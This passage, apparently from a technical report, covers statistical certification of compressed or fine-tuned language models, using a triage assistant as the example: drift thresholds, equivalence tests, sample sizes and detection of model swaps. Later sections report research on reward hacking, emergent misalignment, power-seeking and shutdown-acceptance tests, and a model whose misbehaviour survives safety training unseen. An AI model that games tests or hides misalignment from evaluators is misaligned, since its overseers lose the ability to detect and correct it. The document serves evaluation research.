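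A threshold based on noise also favours erratic systems. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) studied language models that score research proposals. Replacing Mistral-Small 3.1 with version 3.2 changed 59% of the proposals in the top 30%. But scoring the proposals twice with the same version changed about 45%, so the update added 14 points. An update from Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 added 12. Relative to the noise floor, the two updates look equally mild, yet Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score and was useless for choosing between them.

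Helcig and colleagues call a compressed model lossless "for all practical purposes" if it stays within the original's run-to-run variation. On their benchmarks this variation is about 1%, and some models stay within it at only 3.3 bits per weight. This seems a sensible standard for a chatbot that answers general questions. But on a test where the original gets 80% right, a relative change of 1% is 80 answers in 10,000, so the standard is far too coarse to detect a harm that occurs once in 10,000 answers.

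The noise floor is still useful as a lower limit on the thresholds a given test can check. If the threshold lies below the noise floor, even the original would fail a comparison with itself. The testers then have to reduce the noise, for example by fixing the random draws or averaging over many runs. Raising the threshold instead would let the original pass, but it could also admit unacceptable drift.

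### Borrowing a margin from medicine

Medicine has used fixed margins for decades, and the best known applies to generic drugs. A manufacturer gives volunteers the generic and the original and measures how much of the drug reaches the blood and how high its concentration rises. Regulators usually accept the generic if the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the averages lies between 80% and 125%. The upper limit is 1/0.8, so the range treats the two products symmetrically. The range reflects a judgement that a difference in exposure of about a fifth is clinically unimportant for most drugs. Where small differences matter, as with the transplant drug tacrolimus, European regulators narrow the range for total exposure to about 90–111%.

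Trials of new drugs often use a non-inferiority margin, the largest amount by which the new drug may be worse than an established one. Statisticians estimate from earlier placebo trials how much benefit the established drug reliably provides, then decide how much of that benefit the new drug must keep, often half. If the established drug prevents at least 6 deaths per 100 patients and the new drug must keep half of that benefit, the margin is 3 deaths per 100.

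The second rule gives a strange result for the triage assistant. Suppose patients who decide for themselves would miss 51 emergencies in 10,000 cases. The assistant misses 1, so it catches 50 more than they would, and a compressed version that keeps half of this benefit could miss 26 and still pass. Doctors may accept such a loss in a drug trial because the new drug has fewer side effects or helps patients who can't take the old one. But the compressed assistant's main advantage is that it runs on cheaper hardware, and the hospital already has the original.

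The 80–125% range doesn't apply to drift directly, because an unchanged system has zero drift and a ratio needs a non-zero reference. It could apply to the miss rate, which would have to stay between 0.8 and 1.25 misses in 10,000. But if clinicians assess separate conversations for each version, a 90% interval that narrow requires about 109 misses in about 1.1 million conversations per version, even when the two observed rates are identical.

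The reasons behind the medical margins also don't carry over well. A generic contains the same active molecule as the original, and dose trials show how the effect varies with the concentration in the blood. No comparable curve relates drift to harm. Felicio's two pruned copies of Gemma, for example, had the same KL divergence but opposite changes in accuracy. Braun, Vasilyev and colleagues (2021) had a similar problem with automatic scores for text summaries. In *Does Summary Evaluation Survive Translation to Other Languages?*, they note that a chemical process might determine the margin in medicine, while their own field has no strong basis for choosing one.

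A certifier can borrow the form of these rules. They require the whole confidence interval to lie inside the margin, and they tighten the margin where small differences are dangerous.

### Weighing needless recertification against missed harm

A threshold that is too low sends harmless versions to a full assessment, and one that is too high lets harmful versions through. If the certifier can quantify the loss from each kind of mistake, the best threshold is the one with the lowest expected loss.

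Suppose a full assessment of the triage assistant costs $150,000 (1,500 clinician hours at $100 each), and each version handles a million conversations before the next one replaces it. A version that doubles the miss rate causes 100 more misses. If the certifier values the harm from each miss at $500,000, the total harm is $50 million. Recertification is worthwhile whenever the probability of such a doubling exceeds 150,000/50,000,000, or 0.3%, provided the assessment would catch it.

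To turn this into a drift threshold, the certifier also needs to know how drift relates to harm. Suppose 2% of compressed versions double the miss rate and the rest are harmless. Drift here is the share of conversations in which the urgency advice changes, and the percentages in the table are invented.

| Drift threshold | Harmless versions recertified | Harmful versions let through | Expected cost per version |
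|---|---|---|---|
| Recertify every version | 100% | 0% | $147,000 |
| 0.1% | 60% | 1% | $98,000 |
| 0.3% | 20% | 5% | $79,000 |
| 1% | 5% | 30% | $307,000 |
| Never recertify | 0% | 100% | $1,000,000 |

At a threshold of 0.3%, for example, needless assessments cost 0.98 · 0.20 · $150,000 = $29,400 per version and missed harm costs 0.02 · 0.05 · $50 million = $50,000. The total of $79,400 is the lowest in the table. If the certifier values each miss at $500 million instead, the total is about $529,000 at a threshold of 0.3% and about $188,000 at 0.1%. Recertifying every version is then cheapest, because needless assessments cost 0.98 · $150,000 = $147,000 and no harm is missed.

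This method makes the trade-off explicit, but its most important inputs are the least well known. Filling in the second and third columns with real data would require full assessments of many modified versions, including enough harmful ones, and the drift bound was supposed to make such assessments unnecessary. The developer also pays for recertification while patients bear much of the harm from missed emergencies, so a developer who counts only its own expenses will choose a threshold that is too high.

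### How much depends on the margin

The choice of margin can decide whether two models count as equivalent. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, trained small language models that send each token to a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. They tested whether five ways of choosing the experts produce models that predict text equally well, as measured by loss, the average negative log-probability that a model gives to the actual next token. Five of the 10 pairs counted as equivalent with a margin of 0.02, and all 10 did with a margin of 0.03.

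One pair only just passed at 0.03. Its loss difference was −0.023, with a 90% interval from −0.030 to −0.017, so the lower end lay exactly on the margin. When Ternovtsii and Bilak recalculated the interval to allow for similarities between neighbouring batches of text, one version ran from −0.031 to −0.019, slightly outside the margin, although they still list the pair as equivalent. They justify 0.03 by noting that two training runs of the same design differed by 0.013, and that a design they consider clearly different was 0.033 better than the best of the five. Both figures come from the same experiments as the ten pairs, so they don't independently justify the margin.

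Other comparisons are also sensitive to the choice of margin. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026), human raters judged how far the answers of ten chat models departed from expert answers. Two models came much closer to the experts than the other eight, which had similar scores. All 28 pairs among these eight were equivalent with a margin of 5 percentage points, and 24 were with a margin of 3. Braun and colleagues tested whether automatic summary scores agree with human ratings as well after translation as they do in English. Before correction for multiple tests, 56% of the comparisons were equivalent under a fixed margin of 0.05, 42% when the margin was the largest difference between experts, and only 17% when it was the standard deviation between individual experts.

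The certifier has to fix the margin before anyone sees the data, because testers who know the confidence interval can always find a margin that contains it. A developer could make a reasonable-sounding case for a margin of 0.5% if the triage assistant's drift bound turned out to be 0.41%, or for 0.8% if it turned out to be 0.7%. No system can fail a threshold chosen this way, so passing it provides no evidence that the drift is acceptable.

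Zhang and Yang acknowledge this in their own work. For several effects they failed to detect, they report the smallest margin that would contain the 90% interval. They call these margins exclusion bounds, meaning that the data rule out larger effects, but they do not claim equivalence. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) describes one experiment with no preset margin, so an interval that included zero meant only that the researchers had detected no effect. For a later experiment, they set a margin of 2 percentage points in advance and would claim equivalence only if the entire interval lay inside it.

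A margin set in advance can produce results the researchers didn't want. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of models that grade essays, preregistered the hypothesis that new model versions would differ in severity but agree with human graders as well as before. None of the five version changes passed the equivalence test for agreement. Agreement measurably changed in four, and the result for the fifth was inconclusive.

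Certifiers can use data to choose a threshold, as long as they then apply that threshold to new data. Zhang and Yang set their audit thresholds by convention after seeing some of their results, but kept those thresholds fixed when they tested two later pairs of models.

### One threshold or several

A single threshold on overall drift is simple, but it must be strict enough for the most serious harm that drift could cause. If the triage assistant may cause at most 1 additional missed emergency in 10,000 conversations, a threshold on all changes of advice has to be 0.01%, even though most of those changes may only lead to needless hospital visits. With separate thresholds, the certifier could allow 0.01% for missed emergencies and 2% for needless visits. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* takes this approach when a model or prompt changes, with separate checks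 for new factual errors, weaker refusals, leaks of sensitive information and bias.

A single number also doesn't show what kind of change has occurred. Zhang and Yang distinguish three kinds that require different responses. If all scores shift by a similar amount, recalibration may be enough. If the order of the proposals changes, someone has to score them again. If nearly all scores collapse to one value, the new model shouldn't be used. Judged by its average score alone, Mistral-Small 3.2 had only become more lenient, which would have suggested recalibration.

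Equivalence on an overall measure doesn't ensure equivalence on specific tasks either. Ternovtsii and Bilak tested three of their five designs on three benchmarks with a margin of 2 percentage points, and only 1 of 9 comparisons passed. The design with the lowest loss scored worst on two of the benchmarks. However, the comparison is weak evidence because the models were so small that they performed close to guessing.

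Using several thresholds gives a harmless version more chances to fail. If it passes each of five independent tests with probability 0.9, it passes all five only 59% of the time. The risk of approving a harmful version doesn't grow in the same way, because that version still has to pass the test for the property it has damaged.

### Whether improvement counts as drift

Total variation, KL divergence and flip rates don't distinguish better behaviour from worse. If a modified triage assistant corrected half of the original's errors and changed nothing else, its drift would be above zero, and a strict threshold could reject it. *AltRA-Test* (2026) shows how large this effect can be in a test of whether a language model can replace a human annotator. A model that was better than the human passed 98.4% of the time when the test only limited how much worse the model could be. It passed 3.0% of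 the time when the test also limited, by the same margin, how much better it could be.

A one-sided limit therefore usually makes more sense for a safety certificate, but a limit on the net change in a score can leave many new errors undetected. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) compared five pairs of successive versions from four model families on MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult exam questions. Accuracy rose by 2.1 points from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, but Qwen3 wrongly answered 365 (29.3%) of the 1,245 questions that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly. Even Gemma 2, which gained 14.2 points over its predecessor, wrongly answered 24.7% of the questions its predecessor had answered correctly.

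A certifier can avoid this by limiting new harms instead of the net change. The modified triage assistant can newly miss an emergency only if its advice became less urgent. If 28 of the 30 changed conversations moved to more urgent advice and 2 to less urgent, at most 2 of the 10,000 can be new misses. Clinicians would have to read only those two to find out whether either patient had an emergency, which takes six minutes instead of hundreds of hours.

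But a one-sided limit on misses alone would also approve an assistant that sends everyone to hospital. The assistant therefore needs a second limit on needless visits, which is another reason to set separate thresholds. Two-sided limits are still appropriate where other people or systems depend on stable behaviour. If a model scores job applications and everyone above 70 gets an interview, a more lenient version changes who is interviewed as much as a stricter one does, even if its scores are more accurate.

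### Successive modifications

Developers often modify a system many times. If the certifier compares each version only with the previous one, small admissible changes can add up to a large one. Total variation satisfies the triangle inequality, so after n steps of at most d each, the distance from the original is at most n · d. Ten modifications that each use the full limit of 0.0001 can raise the triage assistant's miss rate from 1 to 11 in 10,000, even though each one passes.

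With other measures, the total can grow faster. Each step in the table is sized so that, on its own, it could at most double the original's miss rate.

| Limit on each step | Highest miss rate per 10,000 after 1 step | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation of 0.0001 | 2 | 11 |
| KL of about 0.00004, newer version first | 2 | 28 |
| Max-divergence of ln 2 | 2 | 1,024 |

Max-divergences also add up to at most n · d, but each step allows the rate to double, so ten steps allow it to grow by a factor of 1,024. KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, so the total divergence can exceed the sum of the steps. In the example, the tenth version's KL divergence from the original is about 170 times the limit for a single step.

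In Felicio's analysis of compression, when a small change moves a model's token scores by ε, the gap between its two leading tokens moves in proportion to ε, but KL grows with ε². Ten equal changes in the same direction therefore produce about 100 times the KL of one. A developer who fine-tunes a model ten times, each time with a KL of 0.001 nats per token from the previous version, could end up about 0.1 nats from the original if the changes share a direction. That is close to the median for plain rounding to 4 bits. If the changes were in unrelated directions, the total would be only about 0.01 nats. Felicio studied single alterations, not sequences, so this is an extrapolation.

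Drug researchers use the term bio-creep for the gradual decline that results when each new treatment may be slightly worse than the last. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) simulated this process for medical software and found that bio-creep occurred regularly under simple approval policies that didn't control the overall error rate. Two policies that did control it limited bio-creep and still approved most of the useful updates. Errors in the tests add to the problem. If each test has a 5% chance of passing a harmful version, and a developer submits 20 harmful versions, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that the usual methods for controlling such errors assume that the data always come from the same distribution.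 That is unlikely for a triage assistant used through several flu seasons.

The simplest remedy is to compare every version with the original. The limit on total drift then stays at d regardless of the number of versions, and a harmful version that passes by mistake doesn't lower the standard for the next one. If comparing every version with the original is impractical, the certifier can add up the total variation bounds of the individual steps and require a full assessment when the sum reaches the threshold. With both methods, intended improvements also count towards the threshold, and a later version can become the reference only after a new full assessment.

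Testers must also be able to run the original to compare the modified system with it, and they may lose access if an outside company hosts the model. During the essay-grading study in *LLM Judges as Raters*, the provider restricted access to Claude Sonnet 4, the older model in one of the comparisons. Stored outputs are only a partial substitute, because they don't show how the original would have responded to a new input.

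## Testing a modified system against the threshold

Once the certifier has fixed a threshold, testers have to show that the modified system's drift stays below it. They can compare the two systems only on a sample of inputs, so the measured drift has sampling error. The type of test determines whether a small sample helps or hurts the developer.

### One test from start to finish

For the compressed triage assistant, a test could run as follows:

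1. The testers draw conversations at random from the hospital's records, so that each complaint is about as common in the test as in use.
2. They give the patients' messages to both systems and extract the urgency level that each system recommends.
3. They count the conversations in which the two levels differ. The share of such conversations is the measured drift.
4. They calculate an upper confidence limit for the drift, usually at 95%.
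5. They accept the modified system only if this limit is below the threshold.

In the earlier example, 30 changes in 10,000 conversations gave an upper limit on drift of 0.41%, so the system failed at a threshold of 0.35%. If its true drift is 0.30%, the testers need about 82,000 conversations to give it an 80% chance of passing. Testing that many is practical because no clinician has to read them.

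Step 2 needs more care if the systems choose their words at random. For the chest-pain patient, two runs of the original recommend different levels 5.9% of the time. The original and the modified system disagree 7.8% of the time, although the total variation distance between their output distributions is only 2%. Total variation cannot exceed the rate of disagreement, so a limit on disagreement is still a valid drift bound, but a loose one.

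Subtracting the noise floor doesn't fix this. Suppose the original sends half of the patients with some complaint to a GP and half home, choosing at random, and the modified system sends them all home. The two systems disagree half the time, but so do two runs of the original, so the subtraction gives zero even though the total variation distance is 0.5. For a tighter figure, testers have to run each system many times on the same conversation and estimate how often it recommends each level.

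Repeated runs can't replace new conversations, because ten replies to one patient still cover only one case. Kaplan asked each question in six wordings and found that the correlation between the answers increased the variance of a comparison up to threefold. He therefore calculated his confidence intervals by resampling whole questions, not single replies.

The testers also have to score both systems the same way. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only the rule for extracting final answers, and one model's measured accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 23.2% to 56.6% with identical outputs. Changing a language-model judge can also shift scores. Zhang and Yang found that Qwen 3.6 scored the same research proposals about 0.3 standard deviations more leniently than Qwen 3.5. If testers reuse the original system's old scores but score the modified system with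 a newer judge, they will record the difference between the judges as drift.

### Testing for a difference and testing for equivalence

In an ordinary significance test, testers assume that the two systems are the same and look for evidence that they differ, which a small sample rarely contains. If neither version of the triage assistant misses an emergency in 1,000 conversations, the test finds no difference, but the modified version could still miss emergencies in 30 of every 10,000 conversations, thirty times the certified rate.

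Large samples cause the opposite problem, because two systems with different weights almost always differ a little. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) notes that with more than 11,000 paired trials, even an effect far too small to matter will be statistically significant. In *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, a difference test found gaps between the two languages for four models. The largest gap was 4.8 percentage points, well within the benchmark's 10-point margin.

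An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Testers assume that the difference is at least as large as the margin, and have to show that it is smaller. The standard procedure uses two one-sided tests, often abbreviated to TOST. For a margin m:

1. Test whether the data rule out a difference of +m or more, at the 5% level.
2. Test whether the data rule out a difference of −m or less, also at the 5% level.
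3. Declare the systems equivalent only if both tests succeed.

This is the same as requiring the whole 90% confidence interval to lie between −m and +m. A 90% interval is enough because it leaves 5% on each side and the true difference can't be both below −m and above +m, so the risk of wrongly declaring equivalence stays at 5%.

Suppose the certifier wants the share of patients sent to the emergency department to stay within 1 percentage point of the original's. The compressed assistant newly sends 1.7% of patients there and no longer sends another 1.3%, a net increase of 0.4 points. The standard error of this difference is about √(0.03/n), because 3% of patients changed groups. The verdicts depend on the number of conversations n:

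| Conversations | 90% interval, in points | Difference test | Equivalence test, margin 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | −0.9 to +1.7 | no difference found | not equivalent |
| 10,000 | +0.1 to +0.7 | difference found | equivalent |

A developer does best with a smaller sample under the difference test but has a reason to collect more data under the equivalence test.

For missed emergencies, only an increase matters, so the first of the two tests is enough. But a one-sided test doesn't necessarily require evidence that the modified system is within the threshold. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) proposes a one-sided version of McNemar's test, which uses only items that exactly one of the two models gets right. This is a sensible way to catch a degraded model, but a degraded model may still pass because the test had too few items to detect the change.

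A system can also fail an equivalence test with a fixed margin, even when the sample is large enough for others to pass. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) compared models on 635 rules with a margin of 5 points. A setup with GPT-5.3-chat counted as equivalent to GPT-5.2, while the best setup with GPT-4.1 would have needed a margin of 12 points. Each model answered only once, so the intervals don't account for variation between runs.

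Developers who call a compressed model equivalent to its original seldom run such a test. Singh examined 16 published claims of this kind from research papers, model descriptions and software documentation. None stated a numerical margin in advance, and none released item-by-item results for the tasks used to support the claim. Nobody else can therefore check the claims, though they may be true.

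Comparing two compression methods is harder still. Singh compressed Qwen2.5-7B to 4 bits with two common methods and tested both copies on 1,000 mathematics problems. Their accuracies differed by 0.58 points, but 17.7% of the answers switched between right and wrong. Both methods use a small sample of text to calibrate the compression, and changing only that sample reversed which method scored higher in 5 of 8 combinations of model and test. A developer who compares the methods in a single run may therefore choose one that scored higher only because of its calibration sample.

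### How many conversations a test needs

If the true rate of changed decisions is r, the chance of seeing none in n conversations is about e^(−rn). This falls to 5% when rn is about 3. So if testers see no changes in n conversations, they can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A threshold of 0.0001 therefore requires about 30,000 conversations with no changed decisions.

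Such a strict plan also rejects many systems that should pass. The plans in the table allow more changes but require larger samples. All of them support a limit of 0.0001 at 95% confidence.

| Changes allowed | Conversations | Chance of passing, true rate 1 in 100,000 | Chance of passing, true rate 5 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | 47,000 | 92% | 31% |
| 5 | 105,000 | over 99% | 57% |
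| 10 | 170,000 | over 99% | 77% |

Testing the miss rate itself takes more work. Suppose the original is known to miss 1 emergency in 10,000 and the certifier requires a modified system to miss fewer than 2 in 10,000. In 100,000 conversations, a system at that limit would miss about 20 and a system as good as the original about 10. If the certifier allows up to 12 misses, the system at the limit has a 4% chance of passing, and the system as good as the original has a 79% chance, which is the test's power. If the testers also had to estimate the original's rate from a separate sample, they would need about 124,000 conversations for each version.

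Clinicians would need 5,000 hours to judge 100,000 conversations at three minutes each. Counting the conversations in which the compressed assistant gives less urgent advice than the original takes much less work. Every new miss requires such a change, so finding none in 30,000 conversations limits the rate of added misses to 0.0001 without any clinician review. This works only if the compressed assistant almost never gives less urgent advice than the original, even to patients who don't need urgent care.

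Testers can also save work by using only conversations that involve an emergency, the only ones in which a miss is possible. If 2% of conversations involve an emergency, a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 conversations is 1 in 200 emergencies, and the rule of three requires only 600 emergencies without a miss. This works if the hospital knows accurately what share of conversations involve an emergency and can find a fair sample of past emergencies. Hospital records may leave out the cases that matter most, patients who were wrongly told to stay at home and never came in.

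For accuracy on a benchmark, the sample size depends mainly on how often the two systems disagree. Singh gives the formula

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² · p_d / m²

where p_d is the share of items that one system gets right and the other wrong, and m is the margin. In 1,707 public comparisons of compressed and original models that Singh collected, p_d is typically 0.14 for the MMLU exam questions, so a margin of 2 points requires 2,164 items. GPQA is a harder test, but its p_d is only 0.048, and 749 items are enough. Halving the margin quadruples both numbers. Treating the two systems' results as unrelated samples would raise the MMLU figure to 7,727, because it ignores that both systems answered the same questions.

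These numbers, which Singh presents as giving 80% power when the true difference is zero, are too low for a two-sided test. The formula gives each of the two one-sided tests an 80% chance of success. One fails when the measured difference is too high and the other when it is too low, so both succeed only 60% of the time. Raising that to 80% requires replacing 0.842 with 1.282, which increases the MMLU figure to about 3,000.

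### Detecting that a provider has changed its model

A hospital that rents its assistant from an outside company may first want to know whether the company still runs the approved version. A difference test suits this question because any difference is worth knowing about. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes an early method that needs only the text of the replies. It counts the positions where two replies to the same prompt contain the same token. If replies from different systems agree at fewer positions than replies from the same system, the systems probably differ. To see how large a gap can arise by chance, testers can repeatedly shuffle the replies between the two groups and recalculate the gap.

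Gao and colleagues tried this on quantized and watermarked versions of five models, using 25 Wikipedia passages that the models had to continue. With an average of 10 replies per prompt, the median power was 77.4%. The test was much weaker at telling 16-bit copies from 32-bit ones. It could detect fine-tuning on computer code even though the test prompts were from Wikipedia, which suggests that a narrow modification can also affect a model's output on unrelated text. In the summer of 2024, they checked 31 commercial services running Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. The test detected no difference in the other 20, but this doesn't prove that they matched Meta's weights.

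*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes another method from this line of work. For each prompt, the test takes one reply from the provider and 100 from a trusted local copy, then ranks all the replies by how predictable their words are to the local copy. If the models are the same, the provider's reply is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. Zhu and colleagues also considered providers that send only some requests to an altered model. Averaged over all possible shares of such requests, the test's power was 0.39–0.64 for 4-bit copies and 0.05–0.13 for 8-bit copies, so most 8-bit substitutions would go unnoticed.

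Scoring whole replies this way avoids a weakness of the older kernel test, developed by Gao and colleagues. One provider's software dropped the space at the start of each reply, which shifted every character by one position. The kernel test then reported a difference in every trial, while the rank test reported one in 19%. When Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the kernel test's rate fell to 21%.

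*DiFR* (2025) compares outputs generated with the same random seed, so that fewer differences arise by chance. *You've Changed* (2025) compares the linguistic features of generated texts and considers what happens when a provider switches models while testers are still collecting their sample.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, 2026) look for prompts on which a model's two most likely first tokens are almost tied. At the lowest randomness setting, a tiny change in the weights can break the tie, so one of the two tokens disappears from the replies. They tested the method on nine small models with changes of known size. It gave a randomly chosen changed model a higher score than an unchanged one 90% of the time, and hourly checks would cost an estimated $2.20 a year. The kernel test reached 88% at $67 a year. For models changed by only a single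 step of fine-tuning, the new method's figure was 87%.

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 commercial services for 23 days and found lasting changes in 8. A public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which the provider had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a larger model.

This sensitivity makes the method good for detecting that a model has changed but poor for measuring how far it has drifted. Its prompts are ones where the model's answer is unusually easy to change, so answers change far more often on them than in ordinary use. After the method detects a change, the certifier still needs to run an equivalence test on representative conversations.

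### An instrument calibrated on known amounts of drift

Laboratories check a scale by weighing the same object twice and by weighing objects of known mass. Kaplan applied both checks to tests of a model's disposition, meaning its stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests. His questions tested whether the model declines extra resources or power, whether it accepts being stopped or modified, and whether it refuses harmful requests. The first two areas had 30 questions each, in six paraphrases, and the third had 35 single questions. Another language model labelled the replies.

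For the first check, each of 40 model versions answered every question twice. On the questions about resources and power, the two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 versions, which is the 5% expected by chance.

For the second check, Kaplan fine-tuned models on 6,000 medical answers and varied the share that was subtly harmful. Kaplan compared each one with a copy trained only on correct answers, so that the effect of fine-tuning itself would cancel out. The table shows, in percentage points, how much the share of acceptable answers about resources and power changed.

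| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning on | Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning off | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | – |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | – |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

Kaplan also reports the smallest drift the test would detect 80% of the time. On resources and power, this was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on and about 6.5 to 11 points in the other setups. On harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points. Most of the noise came from the tested models' own randomness and only 2–16% from the labelling model, so adding questions would help more than using a better labelling model. Detecting a drift half as large takes four times as many questions.

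When the test found no drift, Kaplan calculated how much drift it could have missed, using the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% interval. For Qwen with reasoning on and 75% harmful training, that range was ±2.9 points. A second training run with the same data gave ±4.3. With reasoning off and 25% harmful training, it was ±9.2, which rules out very little. These ranges don't include differences between servers, which shifted some readings by up to 3 points. Kaplan compares the ranges with a margin of 5 points but says he had not formally fixed this margin before the measurements, so the ranges describe the remaining uncertainty and don't certify equivalence.

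An overall score would have hidden the drift. In a preliminary run with seven areas of behaviour, fully harmful training lowered the combined score by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, but the share of acceptable answers about resources and power fell by about 18 points. Kaplan had picked out that area because its drop was so large, so part of the drop could have been luck. He measured again with new questions and found a drop of 12 points.

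Letting Qwen reason before answering hid most of its drift. In the model trained on 75% harmful examples, just 256 tokens of reasoning reduced the measured drift from 21 points to 5. Kaplan also replaced the reasoning with rows of dots or a repeated sentence, which reduced the drift from 23 points to about 15, although this result is less certain. Misaligned reasoning followed by an acceptable answer occurred in under 2% of replies, so the model did not seem to be concealing bad intentions. Reasoning may have reduced the drift because the training examples contained none and so mainly changed how the model answers without it.

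Kaplan also measured the model's internal activity along a direction associated with power-seeking. At 75% harmful training, this reading had moved 71% of the way to its value at 100%, even though the model's answers with reasoning on had barely changed. But training on correct answers moved the reading about twice as far as the harmful content then did. Internal readings can therefore show that a model has changed, but interpreting the change as harmful requires a harmless comparison.

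The study used two small models and questions that were easy to recognise as tests, and it did not cover models that hide drift deliberately. Its resolution is also far too coarse for the triage certificate, since a drift of 3 percentage points is 300 conversations in 10,000 and the certifier is worried about one in 10,000. The method is the useful part for the certifier, especially finding out what a test can detect before trusting a result of "no change".

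### Checking the threshold on known modifications

Even a precise test is of little use if the threshold is wrong. To check the threshold, the certifier can collect modifications whose effects are known, run the drift test on each, and count the harmful ones that pass (false acceptances) and the harmless ones that fail (false rejections).

Suppose the certifier collects 40 harmful and 40 harmless versions of the triage assistant. At a threshold of 0.3%, 2 harmful versions (5%) pass and 8 harmless ones (20%) fail, the same rates that made this threshold the cheapest in the earlier cost calculation. But with only 40 harmful versions, the true rate of false acceptance could be as high as 15% at 95% confidence. The expected cost would then be about $179,000 per version, more than the $147,000 per version for recertifying them all. By the rule of three again, the certifier needs 300 harmful versions,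 all of which must fail, to show that at most 1% of harmful modifications pass.

Running 300 full assessments would cost too much, but the certifier can instead create harm of a known size, as Kaplan did with his training data. A simpler way is to send a known share of requests to an altered model, as Zhu and colleagues did. If 2% of conversations are emergencies, sending a random 0.5% of all conversations to a version that misses every emergency adds 1 miss per 10,000 conversations. The certifier then knows the harm without asking a clinician. Such borderline cases are important to include, because showing that a threshold catches disastrous versions is little evidence that it would catch one that doubles the miss rate.

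Harmless modifications are also harder to find than they seem. Even Kaplan's training on correct medical answers lowered refusals of harmful requests by 19 points in Llama and by 31 points in Qwen with reasoning off. A certifier who had labelled these versions harmless would have counted a correct rejection as a mistake. Another run of the unmodified original can safely serve as a harmless case, but it only tests whether noise alone can exceed the threshold.

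The certifier should choose the threshold on some kinds of modification and count its mistakes on others, for example by choosing it on compressed and pruned models and testing it on fine-tuned ones. If both groups contain 4-bit compression, good results show only that the threshold works for 4-bit compression. Leaving out single versions isn't enough, because 100 versions compressed by the same method are likely to fail in similar ways.

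Kaplan describes a study in which Nghiem and colleagues built a monitor of internal activity on four kinds of fine-tuning data and tested it on three others. It separated harmful from harmless training almost perfectly, but three kinds is a small sample. Even if the monitor had made no mistakes, the share of all kinds on which it fails could be as high as 63% at 95% confidence. That calculation also assumes that the three were a random sample of the kinds developers will use, which nobody can ensure.

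### Narrow training that causes broad misbehaviour

Emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehaviour that results from training on a narrow task, is a particularly hard case for a drift threshold. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025, in work that later appeared in *Nature*. As Kaplan recounts, they fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, and it began to give malign answers to unrelated questions, for instance that AI should enslave humanity. The same code had little effect when the training examples presented it as educational. A certifier who looked only at the outputs in the training data would have seen no difference between the two datasets.

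The effect also varies between models and topics. In the original study, Qwen 2.5 models were relatively unaffected by insecure code, but Nghiem and colleagues later made Qwen 2.5 7B misaligned by training it on bad medical advice. If a certifier had used only insecure code for validation, this model would have looked resistant.

In open models, the misbehaviour can be too rare for a small test to detect. When Dickson (2025) fine-tuned nine of them on insecure code, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.07% to 0.68%. Telling these two rates apart with 80% power takes about 1,600 independent replies from each version. Kaplan calculates that telling 0.4% from 0.9% takes about 4,000. Many replies to the same few questions aren't independent, and the evaluation of Betley and colleagues had only eight questions. The rate Dickson measured also doubled when the models had to answer in a structured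 data format, which is how many business systems use them.

Safety training can make misalignment harder to find. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks to earn reward and had become misaligned on six evaluations, including one for sabotage. After further safety training on chat-style prompts, the model looked aligned in chat evaluations but remained misaligned when it acted as an agent. A developer could therefore retrain a model until it passed a chat-based drift test without removing its misbehaviour in other settings.

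Suppose the hospital fine-tunes the triage assistant to fill in billing codes, and the training examples contain many small frauds. Its urgency advice might stay the same in all 30,000 test conversations while it becomes willing to deceive patients about other things. The bound on urgency advice would still be correct for the kind of conversation tested, but it would not cover this deception. The certifier should therefore include versions fine-tuned in this way in the validation set, and test them with reasoning on and off and in every format the hospital uses. If the drift test accepts them, the threshold isn't suitable for fine-tuned versions, even if it works well for compressed ones.

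## What tests leave open about untested inputs

A drift test compares the original and the modified system on a sample, such as 30,000 conversations, but the hospital will use the modified system in conversations that nobody has tested. This leaves three gaps. The logical gap is that no finite number of tests can prove that two systems agree everywhere. The statistical gap is that a random sample puts a bound on the average rate of disagreement, but the rate within a small group of patients can be far higher. The selection gap is that the modification may have changed the system mainly where the testers didn't look. The boldest claims concern the logical gap, but it seems to matter least in practice.

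### Agreement on every test

For any test, somebody could write a program that passes it and is wrong on every other input. Suppose each of the 30,000 tests is a single patient message. The program stores an 8-byte fingerprint of each message, which takes 240 kilobytes. It gives the original system's advice when a message matches a stored fingerprint, and different advice otherwise. The measured drift is zero, although the two systems disagree on almost every message a patient could write.

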